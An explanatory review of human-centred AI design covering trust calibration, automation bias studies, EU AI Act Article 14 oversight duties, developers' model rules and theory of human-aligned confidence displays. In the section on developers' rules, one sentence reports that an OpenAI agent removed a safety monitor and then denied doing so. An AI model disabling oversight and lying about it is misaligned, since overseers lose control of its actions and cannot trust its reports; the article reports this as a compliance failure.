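# Human-centred AI as a design commitment: trust calibration, uncertainty displays and human agency

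## What human-centred AI asks of an interface

Human-centred artificial intelligence (human-centred AI) is an approach to designing AI systems that aims to strengthen what people can do and keep them in charge of the result. It commits the designer of an interface, the part of a system that a person sees and acts on, to keeping people able to oversee the system, criticise its answers and reason without it. Speed and accuracy still matter. Oversight here means watching the system with enough information and power to correct or stop it. Human agency is broader and covers a person's ability to understand, question, change or stop what the AI does, and to think without its help.

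This is a value judgement, so someone who only wants correct answers quickly could reject it without making a factual mistake. Experiments can't prove it, but they can test whether the usual ways of putting it into practice work. Designers mostly try to help people trust the AI as much as it deserves and to show them how uncertain it is. An uncertainty display is any sign in the interface of how likely an answer is to be wrong, such as a percentage, a coloured highlight or a hedge like "I'm not sure".

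### Control against delegation

The argument is much older than chatbots. In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, Shneiderman and Maes (1997) set out both sides in two conference debates. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, in which users point at visible objects, see the effect of each action at once and can undo it. One of his demonstrations put 1,500 films on a chart by year and popularity, with sliders to narrow the choice. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents, programs that learn a person's habits and act on their behalf. One of her agents would sell a second-hand CD while its owner did something else, asking $12 at first and accepting no less than $9.

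Maes argued that people with too much to keep track of have to delegate to software agents. Shneiderman replied that people can take responsibility for a result when they can see and predict what the software will do, and that talk of "intelligent" agents encourages everyone to blame the computer instead. Their positions moved closer as they debated. Maes wanted users to understand an agent and be able to take back control, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms underneath a predictable interface.

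Maes agreed with critics that agents make people dumb to some extent, but compared this to car repair. Someone who never repairs a car never learns how, which is fine as long as a mechanic is always available. Maes also kept to tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm. The mechanic argument works well for film recommendations, but it is much weaker when the person's job is to catch the agent's mistakes.

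Researchers on aircraft and industrial control already had a longer record of delegation going wrong. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted it into misuse, relying on automation too much and failing to monitor it; disuse, neglecting automation that would help; and abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without regard for the people left running the system. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which can outnumber real ones when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs on one shift in a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of healthy shifts. In a thousand shifts it sounds about eleven times, and about ten of those are false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm because it is usually false will also ignore the real one.

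In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) argue that people use trust to decide when to rely on complex machines, because these are often impractical to understand fully. Their review describes cases of both too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry it off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", which can conflict with a company's wish to see its product used. They add that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can judge it more accurately.

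Many designers pictured control as a single scale, based on a ten-level list that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At the lowest level the person does everything, at the highest the computer acts and ignores the person, and each step up in automation reduces the person's control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, and again in a 2022 book, replaced the scale with two axes, human control and automation, and claimed that a design can score high on both.

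His medical example is a pump for pain relief. A plain drip gives a fixed dose, with little automation and little control. In the design he prefers, patients squeeze a trigger when they want more, sensors and machine learning set a suitable dose and prevent an overdose, and hospital staff watch hundreds of pumps from a control centre. A phone camera is another example: it sets focus and exposure by itself, but the user sees the picture beforehand and can tap to move the focus. (At one of the 1997 debates a colleague borrowed Shneiderman's autofocus camera, did not know that it focused on a small central area, and ruined almost every picture.)

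Shneiderman argues persuasively that a system can combine high automation with high human control. But he supports this with examples, not experiments, and says that objective measures of control and autonomy still need to be developed. He also leaves open what to do about skills that fade when the machine does the work, and about attention that wanders when people have little to do. He doesn't always aim for high human control, since an airbag, for example, has to deploy without waiting for approval. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) is stricter and treats high autonomy with low human control as a fault in itself. *Rethinking Generative AI Literacy* (2026) applies the framework to schools, where teachers would use generative AI fully but keep the consequential decisions. It calls this "collaboration", a word Shneiderman rejects for computers.

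### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Trust, in Lee and See's sense, is an attitude. It is how much a person expects the AI to be right or helpful when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the person's behaviour, such as accepting, checking or rejecting the output. Trustworthiness is how well and how dependably the system does its job.

Trust in a system can easily differ from reliance on it. A nurse may distrust a program but follow it anyway for lack of time, and people who are confident in their own skill tend to rely on automation less, however reliable it is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, therefore warns against inferring reliance from trust questionnaires.

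Overreliance is accepting the AI's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. (Researchers score this in several ways that do not always agree.)

One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It produces errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, but twelve of the next 40 were wrong.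 Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The AI was fake, and the researchers had arranged the early successes to make it credible, so the size of the drop does not carry over to a hospital.

*Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a similar result with real patients. In a study of computer-read heart traces, clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%.

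Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a human who does no better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well business students would do. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, including errors. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would decide their bonus. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. An accurate uncertainty display also draws attention to a system's mistakes, so it could lead people to reject good advice.

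*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. This modestly supports giving users control, since a feature that makes people readier to accept advice may also make them readier to accept bad advice.

"Calibration" has two meanings in this literature. Trust calibration means adjusting a person's trust to match how reliable the AI is on the task at hand. Confidence calibration means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Either can exist without the other. Someone who knows from experience that a chatbot gets 60% of a certain kind of question right has well-calibrated trust, even if the chatbot labels every answer "95% sure".

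A well-calibrated model can also be unhelpful. If it gets 80 out of 100 questions right and marks every answer "80%", its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which 20 answers to check. Lee and See use the term "poor resolution" for a similar weakness in people, whose trust barely changes when the system's capability changes a lot.

### A drug dose, from the model to the parent

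The case for showing uncertainty depends on a chain:

1. The model has a usable signal of how likely its answer is to be wrong.
2. The interface shows that signal.
3. The user understands it.
4. The user relies on the answer accordingly.
5. The decision improves.
6. The user's own ability survives.

A parent might ask a chatbot how much liquid fever medicine to give a small child. The pharmacy sells the medicine in two strengths, one twice as concentrated as the other, and the parent doesn't say which they have. If the chatbot replies "8 ml", the dose is correct for the weaker medicine but twice what the child should get if the parent has the stronger one.

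The model needs some signal that this answer is less reliable than most, and it may not have one. If most of its training text concerned the weaker bottle, it could assign a high probability to 8 ml and give that answer just as confidently to the families that dose would harm.

Even if the signal exists, the interface can fail to convey it. A standing notice that AI makes mistakes appears under good and bad answers alike, so the parent learns nothing about this one. Fluent, assured prose may also convey more confidence than the answer warrants, which *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a plausible concern that the studies it covered had not tested directly. Lee and See had already found that trust often depends on surface features, such as a formal photograph, that have no obvious link to what a system can do. They also report a laboratory task in which brightness on the screen showed how reliable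 each source was, and participants gave the more reliable sources more weight. A display can therefore convey this kind of information, at least in a simple task.

If the screen reads "8 ml (70% confident)", the parent can't tell from the percentage that the doubt is about the strength of the medicine in the bottle, and might suspect the arithmetic or the choice of drug instead. "It depends on the strength printed on the label" shows the parent what to check. It might work better for that reason, but this would need testing.

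A parent who fully understands the warning may still give the 8 ml at three in the morning with the child crying. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar situation with 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed for nine simulated patients, and each case contained one dangerous prescription. With no alerts, students missed it in 49.1% of cases. With correct alerts, they missed it in 8.3%. When the software failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead, they missed it in 77.8%. Students missed wrong doses 55 times with no alerts, 9 times with correct alerts and 72 times with faulty ones, over roughly similar numbers of cases.

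The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and the system included a drug reference. Many students did not act on this general warning. The alerts were rule-based, not from a chatbot, and were wrong in about half the cases where they appeared, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model also showed automation bias in their diagnoses.

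Rejecting a wrong answer helps only if the alternative is better. A parent who rightly doubts the chatbot and works out the dose alone may also get it wrong, as the unaided students did about half the time. And if the chatbot is right on 999 dose questions in 1,000, a parent who accepts every answer will probably do better than one who second-guesses it. Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that accepting every answer from an accurate system can improve performance. They still deny that this is appropriate reliance, because the person is not telling right answers from wrong ones, though this objection won't matter to anyone who cares only about outcomes.

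The human-centred reply is that the person's ability also matters for the next decision. A parent who asks every time may never learn to read the strength off a label, and someone who cannot work out a dose will find it hard to notice a doubled one. Maes's example of the mechanic does not answer this concern, because the skill that fades is the one needed for oversight. A user who has lost it will understand the next warning less well and have less to check it against. A display that works in its first month could fail after two years for this reason alone.

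No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Laws and developers' rules show what lawmakers and developers require of an interface, and theory shows what a display would have to do to be useful. Measurements of models test whether the uncertainty signal exists. Experiments with users can test how a warning on the screen affects their decisions, but usually in one short sitting. Only a study that removes the AI can show whether users' own ability lasted. Pooled reviews test whether a result holds beyond one task. Surveys and records of real use can show whether people check answers or stop an AI system, but seldom why.

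## What laws and developers' own rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to making the human-centred commitment a legal duty. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, credit assessment and policing, as well as products such as medical devices. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa as already enforcing similar but less specific requirements.

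### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that makes a system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. If a hospital buys prescribing software, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

*Article 14*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires a provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This aim is narrower than protecting human agency, because a system could meet it for years while its overseers slowly lost the ability to work without the system.

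How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Paragraph 4 then lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
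- (b) remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article names as automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

An inspector can check much of (d) and (e) by trying the controls. The first three depend on what the overseer knows and notices, which a provider can influence but can't guarantee.

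Point (b) requires the provider to help people stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that they are any less prone to it. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of requiring awareness of it.

The article does not require an uncertainty display. A percentage next to each output might satisfy (c), but so might a good explanation or a training course. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, but it does not require any indication of how reliable each output is.

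Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

Under Article 26(2), the deployer also has a duty to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, as *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for compliance staff, points out. Article 14 itself sets out what individual overseers must be able to do but places no duties on them.

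As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment, education and credit. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days before that date and moved it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to an online edition of *Article 14*.

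Even then, a general chatbot that answers a parent's question about fever medicine would probably fall outside both groups. Hospital dosing software could belong to the second if it counts as a medical device. For most everyday use, the closest thing to a rule is the developer's own instructions to its model.

### From interface guidelines to rules for models

Developers first wrote such rules for the people who design interfaces. In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Saleema Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, condensed more than 150 design recommendations into 18 guidelines. Under the first two, designers should make clear what a system can do and how well it can do it. Others recommend easy ways to dismiss or correct the AI, explanations of its actions, and overall controls on its behaviour. Under another, "scope services when in doubt", a system should ask a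 question or do less when it is unsure what the user wants, so the chatbot in the fever medicine example would ask which bottle the parent has.

Amershi and colleagues then had 49 design practitioners check the guidelines against 20 popular products. The practitioners could recognise where products followed or broke the guidelines, but the study did not test whether people make better decisions with products that follow them. All 18 guidelines concern the interaction, and none covers protecting what users can do on their own.

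A chatbot's interface is mostly the model's own words, so a rule about the interface has to be a rule about what the model writes. OpenAI sets such rules in its Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values on 29 October 2026. Under the honesty and transparency value, the model should be truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about. It should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, under the human agency value, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

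The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking penalises both bluffing and hedging everything. However, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, lists "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline, a weak default that context alone can override.

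OpenAI is trying to avoid two opposite failures in how its models handle user autonomy. A model that follows only the letter of its instructions is least useful in cases the user did not foresee. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse", according to a passage of the new Spec quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, the model can point out that the sender of an angry email might regret it, but it shouldn't decide for the sender based on that prediction. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

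Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. A user who finds prompts to reflect tiresome can presumably switch them off. This is consistent with respecting people's choices, including the choice not to think something through, but it gives the weakest protection to those who most want to rely on the model. An overseer under Article 14 has no similar right to release the provider from its duty.

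Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on character and on explaining reasons than the Spec, which sets out rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should admit when it doesn't know something and should not convey more or less confidence than it has, which is close to confidence calibration. Anthropic makes honesty almost, but not quite, an absolute rule.

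The constitution is also more explicit about independent thinking. Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, so someone who asks for a piece of code needn't be given a lesson unless they have said they want to get better at coding. Anthropic compares this with relying on a doctor or an encyclopedia, and adds that the source must be reliable and people's trust must respond to how reliable it is. This is very close to Lee and See's concept of appropriate trust, applied as an aim for a model.

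The endorsement test has the same weakness as Maes's comparison with car repair, because a programmer may be happy never to learn how the code works but still have to approve it.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 and is still asking for feedback. The code sets behavioural boundaries for the company's in-house models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). THE Journal reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These clauses protect the power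 to stop a system, much as point (e) of Article 14 does, but they do less to help a person judge whether an answer is right.

Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft code of conduct, but it plans to use it to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

All these documents are evidence of what companies intend, but models can fall short of them. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the update, the company disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions) had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested compliance more systematically, using prompts aimed at individual statements in developers' published rules and AI models to judge the replies. It found compliance gaps of up to 20% across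 16 models from six developers. The models are now old and the judges were fallible, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems. It is still a good reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its developer's rules, and even perfect compliance would not show that users make better decisions.

### Ben Green's objection

The 2019 guidelines address designers, Article 14 puts its main duty on providers, and the newer company documents govern the model's behaviour. But when something goes wrong, the person using the system is often the easiest to blame.

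In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as risk scores for courts. Green argued that these policies fail in two ways. First, people can't do what the policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it in the wrong cases. Second, the presence of a human makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm.

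The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues shows how this could happen. The students nominally had much of what points (b), (c) and (d) require, yet they missed most of the dangerous prescriptions when the alerts were faulty. A supplier could say that the students had everything they needed, and the blame would fall on the prescriber. Suppliers could use the same defence for approval prompts, which let a user allow or refuse an agent's next action, but there is evidence that these prompts often fail.

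In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, one practitioner interviewed complained that too many people treat human oversight as "a panacea".

Defenders of the Act can reply that its wording is better than what Green criticises. The Act adds oversight to the other requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider can't use a human reviewer to excuse a bad product. The word "effectively" should also rule out a reviewer who is there for show. This is a fair reading of the text, but the protection depends on someone checking whether the oversight works.

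Another response is to accept that overseers are unreliable and design around them. Johann Laux argued in 2023 for "institutionalised distrust", which means writing rules on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, and adding safeguards such as collective decisions. The two-person check in paragraph 5 of Article 14 is a small example. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, sets out four conditions for an effective overseer: power over the system, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Article 14 contributes most to the first two, but an overseer who has both could still let errors through if they are tired or their manager rewards speed.

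These replies grant much of Green's argument, and Green doesn't want to remove people from decisions either. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. The remaining dispute is mostly over who has to prove that oversight works, and when. Green's evidence comes from government decision tools, so it can't show whether, for example, an engineer can stop a malfunctioning machine.

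Showing that human oversight works is possible but takes considerable resources. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between checklists, which are easy to apply but may miss whether oversight works, and experiments with real overseers, which take more resources and depend heavily on context. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. A provider could, for instance, plant known errors in a trial, as Lyell and colleagues did, and count how many the overseers catch, although Article 14 doesn't specify how many they may miss.

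## What theory says a confidence display must do

When a person and an AI disagree, the person does best to follow the AI if it is more likely to be right in that case. If one mistake would be worse than the other, the person should compare what each choice would gain or lose on average. A doubled dose of fever medicine is worse than another hour of fever, so the parent should give 8 ml only if that dose is very likely to be right.

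The rule compares the AI's probability of being right with the user's, and a confidence display shows only the first. A student who gets half of such cases right has good reason to accept advice marked "70% confident", but a specialist who gets 90% of them right should ignore it. So whether a display works depends partly on how well its users know their own accuracy.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

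In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures of how well people apply this rule. Each person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The researchers then look at the cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, how often did the person switch to the right answer?
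- Relative self-reliance: when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, how often did the person keep the right answer?

A good score on either measure means little on its own, because someone who accepts everything the AI suggests scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignores the AI scores the reverse.

Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell whether someone who ends up with the same right answer as the AI changed their mind because of its advice. The researcher also can't tell whether wrong advice led someone to abandon a right answer or merely confirmed a mistake they would have made anyway. Schemmer and colleagues consider that difference ethically important.

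In a test of the two measures, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People who saw only the AI's verdict corrected 29.6% of their errors when the AI was right and kept 71.9% of their right answers when it was wrong. People who also saw which words had influenced the verdict corrected 38.9% and kept 69.5%. The rise in corrections was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the small drop in right answers kept could easily be chance. A gain on one measure can also come with a loss on the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to take more of the right advice than highlighted features did, but people who saw examples also gave up more of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation.

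Nobody can score well on both measures if the AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could notice. In that case, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. A confidence display is meant to solve this problem by marking the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

### Following too often, or on the wrong cases

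Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of being right on some case and the user has a 60% chance. Accepting the advice is the right decision, but the usual definition still counts it as overreliance the one time in ten that the AI turns out to be wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid this by judging a decision on what the user could have known when making it. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and they split the resulting loss in two:

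- Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. It is the gap between an ideal user's score and the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as the real user does.
- Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. It is the gap between that best possible score and the real user's score.

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right on 60. An ideal user would follow the AI on those 60 and score 100. A user who also follows it 60 times, but is right to do so only 45 times, scores 70. This user followed the AI the right number of times, so all 30 lost points are discrimination loss. A user who follows the AI 80 times must be wrong to do so at least 20 times, so can score at most 80. If this user scores 64, then 20 of the lost points are reliance loss and 16 are discrimination loss.

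The two losses need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall can help if they follow it too often or too rarely. To reduce discrimination loss, people need information that differs from case to case. A confidence display should provide that information, which a standing notice that "AI makes mistakes" can't.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which online workers answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations did not help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss. The main estimate of the ideal score treats every outcome in the data as foreseeable, which probably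 exaggerates how much better people could have done, but the conclusion held under a more cautious estimate. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. There, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of human judgement would have added little, so no display could have made those pairs much better than the AI alone.

The distinction also matters when reading new results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a score of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. If an AI is right more often than not, people can improve their score just by accepting more of its advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* criticises researchers for often treating reliance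 on AI and decision quality as the same thing.

### How calibrated confidence can mislead

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that calibrated confidence can fail to solve the problem of discrimination, even when the calibration is perfect and the user is rational. The paper uses "rational" in the modest sense that the user never trusts a prediction less because the AI, or the user, is more confident in it.

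A made-up example shows how this happens. A user is sure about half of her cases and unsure about the other half. Within each half, the AI states 60% confidence for half of the cases and 80% for the rest. The table shows how often the AI is actually right.

| | AI states 60% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where she is unsure | 80% | 60% |
| Cases where she is sure | 40% | 100% |
| All cases | 60% | 80% |

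The bottom row shows perfect calibration, so an audit of the AI alone would find nothing wrong. When the user is unsure, she is right 70% of the time, whatever confidence the AI states. Suppose that in these cases she follows the AI when it states 80% and trusts herself when it states 60%. She is then right 60% of the time in the first half of the cases and 70% in the second, or 65% overall. This rule seems sensible because her own 70% lies between the two stated figures, but she would do better by either ignoring the AI or always following it, each of which gives 70%. The best rule, which hardly anyone would think of trying, is to follow the AI only when it states 60%, which makes her right 75% of the time.

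Calibration fails the decision-maker because it holds only on average. Errors on the cases she is unsure about cancel out errors on the cases she is sure about, but she needs advice on the case in front of her.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that this problem can arise even when the AI displays the exact probability given its input data. Users often have information the AI lacks, such as what a doctor noticed while examining the patient, and this information affects how sure they are.

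Their own proof has the user and the AI each estimate how likely some outcome is, for example that a patient will benefit from a treatment. In a version with illustrative figures, the AI estimates a 50% chance of benefit for each of two equally large groups of patients. The doctor is moderately confident that treatment will help the first group, and it helps 80% of them. The doctor is more confident about the second group, but treatment helps only 20% of them. The AI is calibrated, since the two groups average 50%. The doctor's confidence is also a sound guide across all patients, because the proof includes other groups in which patients benefit more often when the doctor is more confident. The best policy treats the first group and not the second, but a rational doctor will not treat patients less readily when more confident that treatment works. Any rule such a doctor might follow is therefore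 worse than the best policy.

### Confidence that fits the user

The proof also suggests a remedy. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI's confidence *human-aligned* if the outcome never becomes less likely when the user's confidence and the AI's confidence both stay the same or rise. If h is the user's confidence that the outcome will happen, b is the AI's, and h′ and b′ are at least as high, perfect alignment requires that

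P(outcome | h, b) ≤ P(outcome | h′, b′).

With perfect alignment, some rule that trusts higher confidence more is also the best possible rule. Alignment is approximate if the inequality fails by at most a small amount α after setting aside a fraction α/2 of the cases at each level of the user's confidence. The loss from using a rule of this kind is then at most α times a constant that depends on the payoffs. When a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the constant is 2.5, so an α of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

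Multicalibration is one way to meet this requirement. An AI is multicalibrated if its confidence is calibrated within each of several groups of cases as well as overall. Computer scientists introduced the idea to make predictions fair to different groups of people. Here, each group contains the cases in which the user has a particular level of confidence.

Calibration within every group secures alignment because the figure on the screen is then the true rate, whichever group the case belongs to, so a higher figure always means a higher rate. If each figure can be off by up to α/2, then in the worst case the lower figure is α/2 too low and the higher one is α/2 too high. The true rate behind the lower figure can therefore exceed the true rate behind the higher one by at most α.

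In the made-up example, a multicalibrated AI would show the unsure user 80% where it used to show 60%, and 60% where it used to show 80%. She could then follow it whenever its figure exceeds her own 70%, and she would be right 75% of the time. When she is sure, it would show 40% and 100%. The AI would have learned how its old figures relate to the actual odds when this user is unsure, without learning anything new about the cases.

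To do this, a designer would have to make users commit to an answer and a confidence level before the system shows its own confidence figure, which ordinary chatbots don't do. The designer would also need enough past cases at each level to work out the true rates.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then looked for the problem in existing data, which covered 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks: dating paintings, detecting sarcasm, recognising cities and guessing incomes. On every task, people became more confident in an outcome when the AI was more confident in it, as the theory assumes. People with the AI did better than people alone on all four tasks, but better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where alignment was closest. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advised caution until someone varied alignment within a single task.

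### A test with playing cards

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez did this themselves two years later in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), recruiting 703 people to play an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and stated how confident they were that it was red. Then the game showed the AI's confidence that the card was red, and the player could change the guess. Each point won was worth £0.12.

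About 100 people played in each of four groups, and another 302 supplied data for multicalibration. Three of the groups had the same AI, which was perfectly calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards the players saw. Each AI figure went with two piles, one redder than the figure indicated and one blacker. In the least aligned group, the cards shown made the redder pile look blacker and the blacker pile look redder, so players tended to be more confident of red when it was less likely. The largest alignment error is the biggest drop in the true chance of red between cases where neither the AI's nor the players' confidence in red fell. It was 0.20 in the least aligned group, 0.06 in a group that saw a fair sample, and 0.10 in a group whose sample exaggerated the difference between the piles.

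When their first guess was not the best one for the pile, players in the two better aligned groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely to make the best guess on their second try than players in the least aligned group. This fits the theory, but supports it less strongly than it appears to. Misleading cards changed both what players knew and how the AI's figure related to that knowledge. In the least aligned group, the AI also contradicted players less often, so it had fewer chances to correct a wrong guess. The theory is about the best score a rational player could reach, and the researchers calculated that this score hardly differed between the groups.

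The fourth group is the cleaner test. Its players saw cards chosen in the same misleading way as the least aligned group, and only the AI's figures differed, because they had been multicalibrated. This reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. The chance of ending on the best guess rose by only about 2 percentage points, whether players had started with the right guess or the wrong one. The evidence for any improvement was very strong among those who started right but weak among those who started wrong, with odds of about 2.6 to 1. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect from more calibration data or finer adjustments, but this card game is so far the only direct test of the remedy on people.

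### Learning when to follow the AI

With enough practice, users could perhaps discover even a strange rule, such as trusting the lower figure. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) works out how much they would lose in the process. It measures this loss as regret, the total payoff a learner loses while learning the best rule, compared with following that rule from the start.

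Without alignment, the user must learn separately what to do for every combination of their confidence and the AI's. If the user has four confidence levels and the AI has ten, there are 40 combinations. In the worst case, regret over T decisions grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T), where H and B are the numbers of levels for the user and the AI. With perfect alignment, the best rule is a single cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of the user's, so the user has only four cut-offs to learn. Regret then grows no faster than √(H × T × log T), however many levels the AI has. An aligned display can therefore show finer percentages without being harder to learn.

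The researchers checked this by running learning algorithms on the data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. An algorithm that assumed alignment lost less than one that didn't, even though the alignment in the data was imperfect. The income task was the exception, because there the outcome often became less likely as the AI's confidence rose. The test used algorithms rather than human learners, so it shows that the rule is easier to find, but not that people find it.

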